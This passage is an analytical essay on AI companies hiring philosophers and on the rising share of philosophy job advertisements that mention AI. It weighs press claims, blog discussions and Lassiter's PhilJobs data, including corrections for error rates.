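- Robert Long, the former CAIS fellow, ran Eleos AI. Beba Cibralic worked on AI governance and safety at RAND, a policy research organization, and Paul de Font-Reaulx, a graduate student, had held a fellowship from the Future of Life Foundation.

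On 6 July Weinberg added Harvey Lederman, who was joining Anthropic "to work on alignment and character", which means getting its models to have the aims and dispositions the company intends. Lederman was on leave from the University of Texas and said he would continue teaching at New York University.

Weinberg had asked readers for more names, and they suggested about twenty. David Chalmers supplied six of them, including Patrick Butlin at Eleos, Geoff Keeling at Google and Lisa Miracchi Titus, who had given up a tenured post at the University of Pennsylvania and worked on AI policy at Meta. Other readers mentioned Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir.

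Samuel Elgin, a consultant, wrote in the comments that he gives an AI program a moral dilemma, presses it on the weak points in its answer and reports to the company on how well it reasoned. Another commenter did the same work and wondered if it was for the same company. Tim O'Keefe, a specialist in ancient philosophy, had once been an "ontological engineer" at Cycorp, a company that spent decades writing out common sense in formal logic. It hired him because he had taught logic.

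O'Keefe's job shows that AI companies were hiring philosophers long before language models, which is one reason the list can't show a boom. The list mixes permanent staff with consultants, fellows and people who have since left, and it includes a lawyer at Anthropic and someone who models chip designs, whose jobs may have little to do with philosophy. Most entries have no starting date, so they can't show whether hiring sped up. The list also doesn't include the number of philosophers who looked for such work. Thirty-odd names would be a lot out of a hundred, but very few out of several thousand. One commenter, about to finish a doctorate in AI ethics and governance, wanted a job at an AI company but found that most of the openings required programming.

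### The hiring boom in the press

In June 2026 the *Economist* published an article by Benjamin Sutherland on why AI companies were hiring philosophers. Many other articles on the subject followed. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* collected some of them, including a *Business Insider* report of six-figure salaries. *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models* (Mohammad, Detrow and Yu, 2026) is a radio interview with Sutherland from July. Steinbauer (2026) reported a "jobs bonanza" in *August/September 2026*, the news column of the magazine *Philosophy Now*.

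Much of this goes back to Sutherland's article, and some who repeated it had something to gain. The University of Richmond's *Why Are Big AI Labs Hiring So Many Philosophers?* (2026), on the university's careers site, repeated Sutherland's report that some philosophers got offers before they graduated. Northeastern University's *Why big AI labs are hiring so many philosophers* used the article to promote the summer programme that Sloan funds. The University of York's *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026) quoted the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who said the company had "just hired a whole bunch" of philosophers, and listed York's courses. Keohane, in *The AI era is exactly the wrong time*, cited the "hiring spree" to argue against closing the philosophy programme at Dundee.

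The most widely repeated statistic, from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, is that 7% of people who had studied computer science were unemployed, against 5.1% of those who had studied philosophy. The figures are from 2024, before most of the reported hiring, and cover philosophy graduates in every kind of work. They may reflect a bad market for programmers more than demand for philosophers.

The Week also repeated a claim by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that his company had used "hundreds of moral philosophers" to design rules for ChatGPT. He probably didn't mean staff, as Weinberg and his readers named no philosopher who was still at OpenAI.

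Luciano Floridi told the *Economist* that philosophy departments were "haemorrhaging" people. In Leiter Reports' *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers* (2026), Leiter called this "obviously nonsense" and asked for actual figures. He argued that people with philosophy doctorates still far outnumbered the jobs for them, even if a handful left for AI companies. They could both be right, since a few leading departments might lose specialists they can't easily replace while most new PhDs still struggle to find any post.

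In July Weinberg also ran a sceptical guest post, *The Philosophy Job Market Deepfake*, by Aaron Kagan, who has a doctorate in philosophy and cognitive science, has worked at Google and Meta, and founded GraspingAI, an AI research and strategy organization. The title compares the job market portrayed in the news to a convincing forgery. In his introduction, Weinberg wrote that AI companies were "sort of" hiring philosophers. He said the press had tended to portray this as a new career path for people with philosophical training, but the reality was "more complicated and less clear".

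Weinberg's list shows that some philosophers have these jobs, but a career path would also need regular openings that a new graduate could prepare for and have a fair chance of getting. Askell's and Lederman's careers are poor evidence of such openings, since a company that wants one well-known philosopher may not want many unknown ones. Elgin's consulting is open to more people, but he described it as light work.

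Daily Nous' *NYT: "The Revenge of the Philosophy Major"* also quoted a *New York Times* article from July that called AI "a bonanza" for ethicists. It highlighted five people from the article, Askell, Gabriel, Long, Butlin and Keeling, who were all already on Weinberg's list or in the comments below it. The reporter could have found them there, though Askell and Gabriel would have been easy to find anyway.

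### Ethics-washing

Critics also questioned whether the companies were hiring philosophers for ethics-washing, which is using a show of moral concern to make a business look more responsible than it is. According to The Week's summary of a WIRED article by Joel Khalili, hiring philosophers lets a company suggest that its models are advanced enough to need "serious people" and that it cares about safety. The philosophers' research could then become part of the company's marketing. Even philosophers who were free to direct their own work would ultimately answer to investors. Richard Russell Wood, a commenter on Weinberg's list, had voiced a similar suspicion in March, though he hoped the companies would let philosophers do basic research.

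The best explanation for these hires is that philosophers do work that affects the products, since a company that only wanted publicity could get it for less money. The Week's examples include deciding when a model should follow strict rules against lying and when it should weigh good and bad consequences, and writing the "constitution" that Anthropic uses to guide Claude's behaviour. Lederman works on the models' character, and Elgin, a part-time consultant, finds faults in the models' reasoning.

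This shows that the jobs involve real work, but a company can also use that work for publicity. It would help to know whether a philosopher at one of these companies has ever delayed or changed a product against the company's commercial interest, or published a finding that embarrassed the company, which a list of names and job titles doesn't show.

### The autumn of 2026

From September 2026, several of Daily Nous' announcements were about AI doing philosophy. Elliott Thornley, another former CAIS fellow, and Zachary Goodsell of the National University of Singapore set up a competition to measure how well AI can write philosophy. Autonomous AI agents could enter, but a human "custodian" had to give a real name and email address. In *A Request from an AI*, Weinberg (2026) reported that an agent calling itself Clips had produced an essay of about 2,300 words and had written to him about its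 trouble meeting this requirement.

In December the Marc Sanders Foundation added a second prize in the philosophy of mind, for essays that people may write with AI's help. The prize is a one-time pilot, and entrants must remove anything that would reveal whether they used AI, or which model (Weinberg 2026, *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027*). The foundation also advertises on Daily Nous, and its banner for a different prize appeared on the site's post about the Sloan grant the day before. Nothing suggests that Daily Nous announced the new prize because of the advertising, and a prize for AI-assisted philosophy would have been news anyway.

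By 2026 Weinberg had stopped complaining that philosophers ignored AI. In *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* (2026), he wrote that "more and more of philosophy's institutions" were organizing and encouraging research on AI. His new worries included journals flooded with AI-generated submissions.

Lazar was less satisfied. The next day Daily Nous announced *Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing*, a yearly volume that he edits, with an annual conference and a $10,000 manuscript prize from the Cosmos Institute. In Weinberg's *New: Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing* (2026), Lazar says that philosophers still "aren't as involved in the conversation as they should be". He thinks this is partly because many philosophers who work on AI have had to do so alone, at the edge of the discipline. He chose Washington, DC, for the conference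 because he expects people there to decide much of AI's future.

The LSE and Toronto initiatives were both hiring postdocs when Weinberg announced them. The only comment on the post came from a reader signing as "despondent", who called the news excellent. The reader checked PhilJobs every day and worried about how few jobs it listed for people working on AI.

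## What the job figures show about AI and philosophy

The share of PhilJobs advertisements that mention AI has grown a great deal, although the despondent reader saw few AI jobs there. The best figures come from a study that Weinberg requested after a reporter asked him in 2026 whether AI was becoming dominant in philosophy. He gave his impressions, then asked for "hard numbers" from Charles Lassiter, a philosopher at Gonzaga University who had analysed the job market for Daily Nous for years.

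### Lassiter's count

For *AI in the philosophy job market* (2026), Lassiter used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to search PhilJobs advertisements from 2013 to 2026 for AI and related terms, such as machine learning, neural networks, robotics and language models. About 1% of advertisements mentioned such terms in 2013, and 16% did in 2025.

The 16% includes any advertisement that mentions AI "in some capacity" among the specializations, so it covers very different jobs. One PhilJobs listing for a tenure-track post (one that can become permanent) gives its area of specialization as "AI Ethics or Safety". LSE's *Open Position* (2025) asked for expertise in some area of philosophy and for research with a "substantial connection" to AI, which the department interpreted broadly enough to include logic and the philosophy of law.

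Junior posts (tenure-track, fixed-term and postdoctoral) have made up more than half of the AI positions since 2015. Lassiter thinks this strongly suggests that departments see AI as a long-term investment. Junior posts are probably common in other fields too, so the majority alone isn't much evidence. The balance between tenure-track and fixed-term posts is better evidence, since 2016 was the last complete year in which fixed-term posts outnumbered tenure-track ones.

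Most of the hiring is in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong. Lassiter didn't search the government and regional systems that many other countries use, so the ranking partly reflects who advertises in English on PhilJobs.

Only about 14% of the AI advertisements also mention the philosophy of technology, an older field that draws on thinkers such as Martin Heidegger, Hannah Arendt and Don Ihde. Lassiter concludes that hiring neglects historical and non-analytic traditions that could help philosophers think about AI. He is less sure how large the older field is. To estimate how many of its advertisements his keywords missed, he checked 50 random unflagged advertisements from each year. None of the 50 from 2013 qualified, but with a sample that small, up to 7% of that year's unflagged advertisements could still have done so. The philosophy of technology may therefore have appeared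 in several times as many advertisements as AI that year.

### How reliable the figures are

Lassiter removed 27 advertisements that had nothing to do with AI, 15 of them from Wake Forest University, and a further search found 32 AI advertisements that the original keywords had missed. He estimates that about 11% of the remaining flagged advertisements are still false positives, with a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 19%. He puts genuine AI advertisements that the search missed at about 2%, with an interval of 1% to 4%, and their number at roughly 100 to 280 over the whole period.

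The 2% makes sense only as a share of the advertisements that the search did not flag, which far outnumber the AI advertisements. If it were a share of the AI advertisements, 100 missing ones would imply a total of 5,000 and 280 would imply 14,000, but PhilJobs has only about 14,500 jobs of every kind in its database. The table corrects the figures for both kinds of error, assuming that the error rates were the same every year.

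| Per 100 advertisements | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as AI | 1 | 16 |
| Genuine ones among the flagged (89%) | 0.89 | 14.24 |
| Missed ones among the unflagged (2%) | 1.98 | 1.68 |
| Corrected total | 2.87 | 15.92 |

The figure for 2025 barely changes, because the two errors nearly cancel out. The figure for 2013 almost triples, which reduces growth from sixteenfold to about five and a half times. A miss rate of 1% would give eightfold growth, and 4% would give less than fourfold. Lassiter's allowance of 10 to 15% uncertainty "in any given year" is therefore too small for the early years.

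The error rates probably weren't constant, though. Lassiter says the false positives are concentrated in 2013 to 2018. The missed advertisements mostly used terms like "algorithmic fairness" and "trustworthy AI", which were less common in 2013. If the search missed 0.5% of the unflagged advertisements in 2013 and 2% in 2025, growth would be more than elevenfold. AI's share clearly rose by many percentage points, but the "sixteen times" figure is much less certain.

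### The 2020 peak

AI's share of jobs peaked in 2020, fell, and did not recover until 2023. Lassiter attributes this to GPT-3 and the pandemic. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and it received a lot of attention in the press and on Daily Nous. In 2021 and 2022, the number of AI jobs stayed the same while the total number of jobs recovered from the pandemic, so AI's share fell.

The pandemic can also explain much of the rise. Daily Nous' *Much Fewer Academic Philosophy Jobs Advertised This Season* (2020) reported an earlier count by Lassiter of 126 jobs on PhilJobs by the start of that November, down from 267 at the same point in 2019. If ten of those jobs had been in AI each year, AI's share would have risen from 3.7% to 7.9% with no increase in AI jobs. Tenure-track advertisements fell by 73% while postdoctoral ones hardly declined, which would have raised the share further if AI jobs were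 more often postdocs. Lassiter said in Daily Nous' *2023 Philosophy Primary Job Cycle Report* that he is open to treating 2020 as an outlier.

Lassiter had in mind *Philosophers On GPT-3*, a set of nine short essays by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues that Daily Nous published on 30 July 2020. David Chalmers wrote that GPT-3 was showing "hints of general intelligence", and Shannon Vallor wrote about the understanding it lacked. Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, saw "a lot of low-hanging fruit" where machine learning and philosophy meet, and hoped that some readers would agree.

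The timing is possible but tight. Most philosophy jobs appear between 1 July and 30 December, according to Lassiter's *2022-23 Philosophy Job Market Report* (2023), so the essays came out near the start of the main season. But departments usually need approval for a post months ahead, and in the summer of 2020 many universities were cutting jobs. A department with an approved post could still have added AI to the advertisement at the last minute. GPT-3 can't explain jobs advertised before its release, such as the Oxford directorship in December 2019. A jump in the number of AI jobs between 2019 and 2020 would be better evidence for Lassiter's suggestion than a peak in their share.

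### Catching up with bioethics

Before Weinberg had Lassiter's numbers, he warned the reporter not to judge how much philosophy of AI was being done by how much people heard about it. AI is new and socially important, so work on it gets attention and is easy to remember. He agreed that there was a fair amount of hiring, along with new research groups, journals and prizes. But in his introduction to the Daily Nous version of Lassiter's study, *AI in the Philosophy Job Market*, he called a lot of this "just 'catch-up'", because the field was only now reaching the standing that bioethics and other kinds of applied philosophy already had.

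The press coverage gives some support to his warning. Semafor's *AI revolution boosts work for philosophers* quoted a philosophy graduate saying this was "probably the best time to be a philosopher since Aristotle". Moneywise, a personal finance site, identifies the graduate as Henry Ajder, who advises AI startups. In the comments on the *New York Times* article that Daily Nous covered in July, Max DuBoff complained that the article seemed to promise a discussion of philosophy majors but then discussed people with doctorates.

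But Lassiter counted advertisements, not news stories, and one in six is a lot. Philosophy could still be catching up on AI, because a small field grows slowly even when it takes a large share of new jobs. In a hypothetical profession where 2% of philosophers work on AI, 5% of all posts come open each year, and 16% of those go to AI, only about 8% of philosophers would work on AI after ten years. Catching up would also explain Weinberg's complaint in 2022 that philosophers were paying too little attention to AI.

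If he is right, AI's share of the advertisements should eventually fall. Regina Rini, a philosopher at York University in Toronto, described how this might happen in a comment on Daily Nous' *The Demand for “AI & Philosophy” Hires & Expertise*, from the autumn of 2023. When organ transplants and in vitro fertilization made the news in the 1970s, universities quickly hired people to teach bioethics, some of whom were not fully qualified. Demand later settled, and most large departments now expect to have at least one person who can teach it. Rini expected a shortage of trained AI ethicists for about five years, after which demand would settle in the same way.

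One person in a department of fifteen or twenty is 5 to 7% of the department. If 16% of jobs kept being in AI, the field's share would end up well above that range. Lassiter sees no sign of a slowdown yet, so his figures are consistent with Weinberg's view but don't confirm it. A count of bioethics jobs during that field's boom would be a better test.

### Will the appointments be weak?

Brian Leiter drew a gloomier conclusion from Lassiter's study. In Leiter Reports he wrote that "more than 20%" of job advertisements now mention AI, and predicted "a lot of weak appointments" because so few philosophers have real expertise in it. Lassiter's 16% is for 2025, so Leiter was probably using the figure for the first months of 2026. In a reply on his blog, *AI and the job market for philosophers*, Meyvis (2026) pointed out that the 2026 figure rests on partial data, only a couple of hundred advertisements.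 The main hiring season had not begun. If 40 out of 200 advertisements mentioned AI, ten more that did would raise the share from 20% to about 24%.

Meyvis also argued that AI's share rose between 2023 and 2025 because the total number of jobs fell, not because there were more AI jobs. That makes "boom" a misleading word for those years. The fall in jobs fits the general state of the profession in the United States. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *HDS4 Philosophy Profile* reports that departments hired 410 permanent philosophers for 2023–24 after losing an average of 620 a year over the previous two years.

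Meyvis responded to the concern about the quality of appointments by saying that nobody has long experience with generative AI and almost nobody in any field has expertise in all the issues it raises. He added that philosophers have a long tradition of "providing intellectual leadership amid collective ignorance". This is a good reason for philosophers to work on AI, but it doesn't quite answer Leiter's worry that a department that insists on AI may end up with a weaker philosopher than it could otherwise have hired.

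Advertisements like LSE's are a better answer, since a department that accepts an AI connection from any area can choose among many strong candidates. People can learn a field after they are hired to work in it. In the 2023 discussion on Daily Nous, Nick Byrd said that he had got a tenure-track job advertised partly in AI ethics despite having no publications on AI. Another commenter recalled that Daniel Wikler, later a leading bioethicist, had written his dissertation on the philosophy of language. Even so, a department that writes a narrow advertisement in a hurry may choose badly, and counts of advertisements don't show how often this happens.

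### Did the announcements have an effect?

Daily Nous could have encouraged the move to AI by telling people about openings, making the field look respectable, or prompting departments to copy each other.

Telling people about openings affects who applies, but it doesn't create jobs, so it can't explain the rise that Lassiter found. People looking for academic jobs would also see most of these openings on PhilJobs. The Effective Altruism Forum post *EA research organizations should post jobs on philjobs.org* recommended that site to organizations that wanted to recruit philosophers. Daily Nous probably matters more for prizes and summer programmes, which people may not be looking for. Its comments can help too. After Byrd described his job, a reader who was sceptical of the "AI craze" but had considered applying for such jobs said it was helpful to know that publications on AI weren't necessary.

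The essays on GPT-3 show how the site could make AI look respectable. A graduate student who saw Chalmers and Vallor take language models seriously might have felt safer writing a dissertation about them. Any effect would take years to appear, because the student would first have to finish a doctorate, and it would mainly increase the number of candidates. The essays could affect the number of jobs only if they also persuaded the people who decide which jobs to advertise.

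Departments could copy each other after reading about new posts and centres on Daily Nous, but they can also see their rivals' advertisements on PhilJobs. Weinberg's own department at the University of South Carolina advertised a tenure-track post in the philosophy of AI in 2025. By then about one advertisement in six mentioned AI, so his colleagues could easily have got the idea without Daily Nous.

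In 2023 some readers thought departments were following a fashion. Ian Olasov called the new jobs "reactive to a fault" because departments were making commitments for years or decades in response to something in the news. A former head of a small college's philosophy programme agreed that administrators chased fads, saying they looked for disciplines in the mass media that they hoped to sell to prospective students. If that is typical, the mass media influenced hiring more than Daily Nous did.

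Money is a more direct cause, because a grant can pay for a job that would not otherwise exist. Besides the large grants for research centres, universities have their own hiring programmes. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Assistant Professor of Philosophy (RISE-AI) Notice of Filing* carries the label of a university-wide programme. In *When There’s no Fun in Funding*, a guest post on Daily Nous, Herzog, Hoijtink and colleagues argue that outside money can also change which questions researchers ask. For example, researchers may study how to use self-driving cars accountably and stop asking whether anyone needs them.

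Some funders also expect a project to include an ethicist. In a comment on that post, Paula Boddington, who has written a book on AI ethics, recalled joining a European genomics project almost twenty years earlier and finding basically nothing to do. The position had helped the project get its grant. AI projects could create jobs in the same way, regardless of what departments thought of the subject.

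Student demand also matters. A senior philosopher in Britain told one reader of Lassiter's study that his department wanted to hire in AI because students were asking for a course on it. Another reader replied that this didn't explain why almost all the advertisements wanted a research specialist, since a non-specialist can teach a course. The objection is fair, but a department may need the promise of enrolments to get a post approved and then prefer to fill it with a researcher. Shay Allen Logan said in 2023 that a dean would be "vastly more receptive" to a request for a job connected to AI than to almost any other in philosophy. Logan also thought much of this hiring would not happen otherwise.

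The release of new models probably caused much of this. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, AI's share of the advertisements recovered in 2023, and by that autumn Weinberg had counted more than 20 jobs that season. This timing is stronger evidence than the timing of GPT-3's release. Weinberg attributed the demand to the popularity of language models, administrators' wish for "enrollments and research dollars", and more funding from industry and government, without mentioning his own site.

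New AI models would lead to more announcements on Daily Nous and more AI jobs even if neither affected the other, so a rise in both doesn't show that one caused the other. Better evidence would be a department that decided to hire in AI after reading on the site that another department had done so, or a group of applicants who had heard of a programme only there. Without such evidence, it seems most likely that the site influenced some individual philosophers but had little effect on the number of jobs.

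### Pressure and resistance

One reader of Lassiter's study, signing as Crantor of Soli, compared AI to a Wal-Mart that drives out a town's small shops, and said that someone who works on ancient philosophy or metaphysics must now apply for a job with AI in the title. Another advised philosophers to "throw a bone" to AI in some of their publications and go back to their own interests once they had a job. If many do this, more philosophers will publish on AI than want to study it.

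In 2023 a commenter called it absurd to treat AI as one of the most important areas to hire in, because climate change was a much larger threat. David Wallace replied that hiring also reflects how much new philosophical work there is to do. He thought that nuclear war was a more serious risk than AI, but that its basic problems hadn't changed much in sixty years. This is a good reason for a department not to hire simply according to the size of a threat, but it doesn't show that AI should get one job in six.

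Philosophers also feel pressure to use AI in their work. In February 2026, Himmelreich and Meyer's *Can AI Write a Useful Philosophical Literature Review?* presented PhilLit, a free tool that runs on Claude. It searches academic databases, checks the details of each citation and writes an overview of 3,000 to 4,000 words. Alexei Kazakov objected that reading philosophy should be one of the joys of the job, and asked whether a novelist would want an AI tool to read fiction for them. Wallace answered that philosophers should do the reading themselves if the aim of research is to become a better person, but should judge the tool by its results if the aim is to add to what people understand.

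A commenter signing as Norma Jean Wexler thought the argument was beside the point, because philosophers who refused to use AI would lose out to those who published more with its help. Another found this depressing but probably right. A week later, in Daily Nous' *An AI Analyzes Philosophers’ Discussion of AI*, Weinberg shared a reader's experiment with ChatGPT. When asked to predict the reaction to PhilLit, ChatGPT expected curiosity, cautious optimism and some scepticism. After processing the real comments, it described a "deeply divided community". Several readers disliked the experiment too, and one was upset that anyone would feed colleagues' comments to an AI without asking them. These are the views of people who chose to comment, so they don't show how many philosophers agree.

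A reader called Michel objected that even if AI is a fad, a couple of boom years in hiring could change what philosophers work on for a long time. In Michel's view, the people departments hire now will have to publish on AI and will train graduate students, who will look for jobs in the same field.
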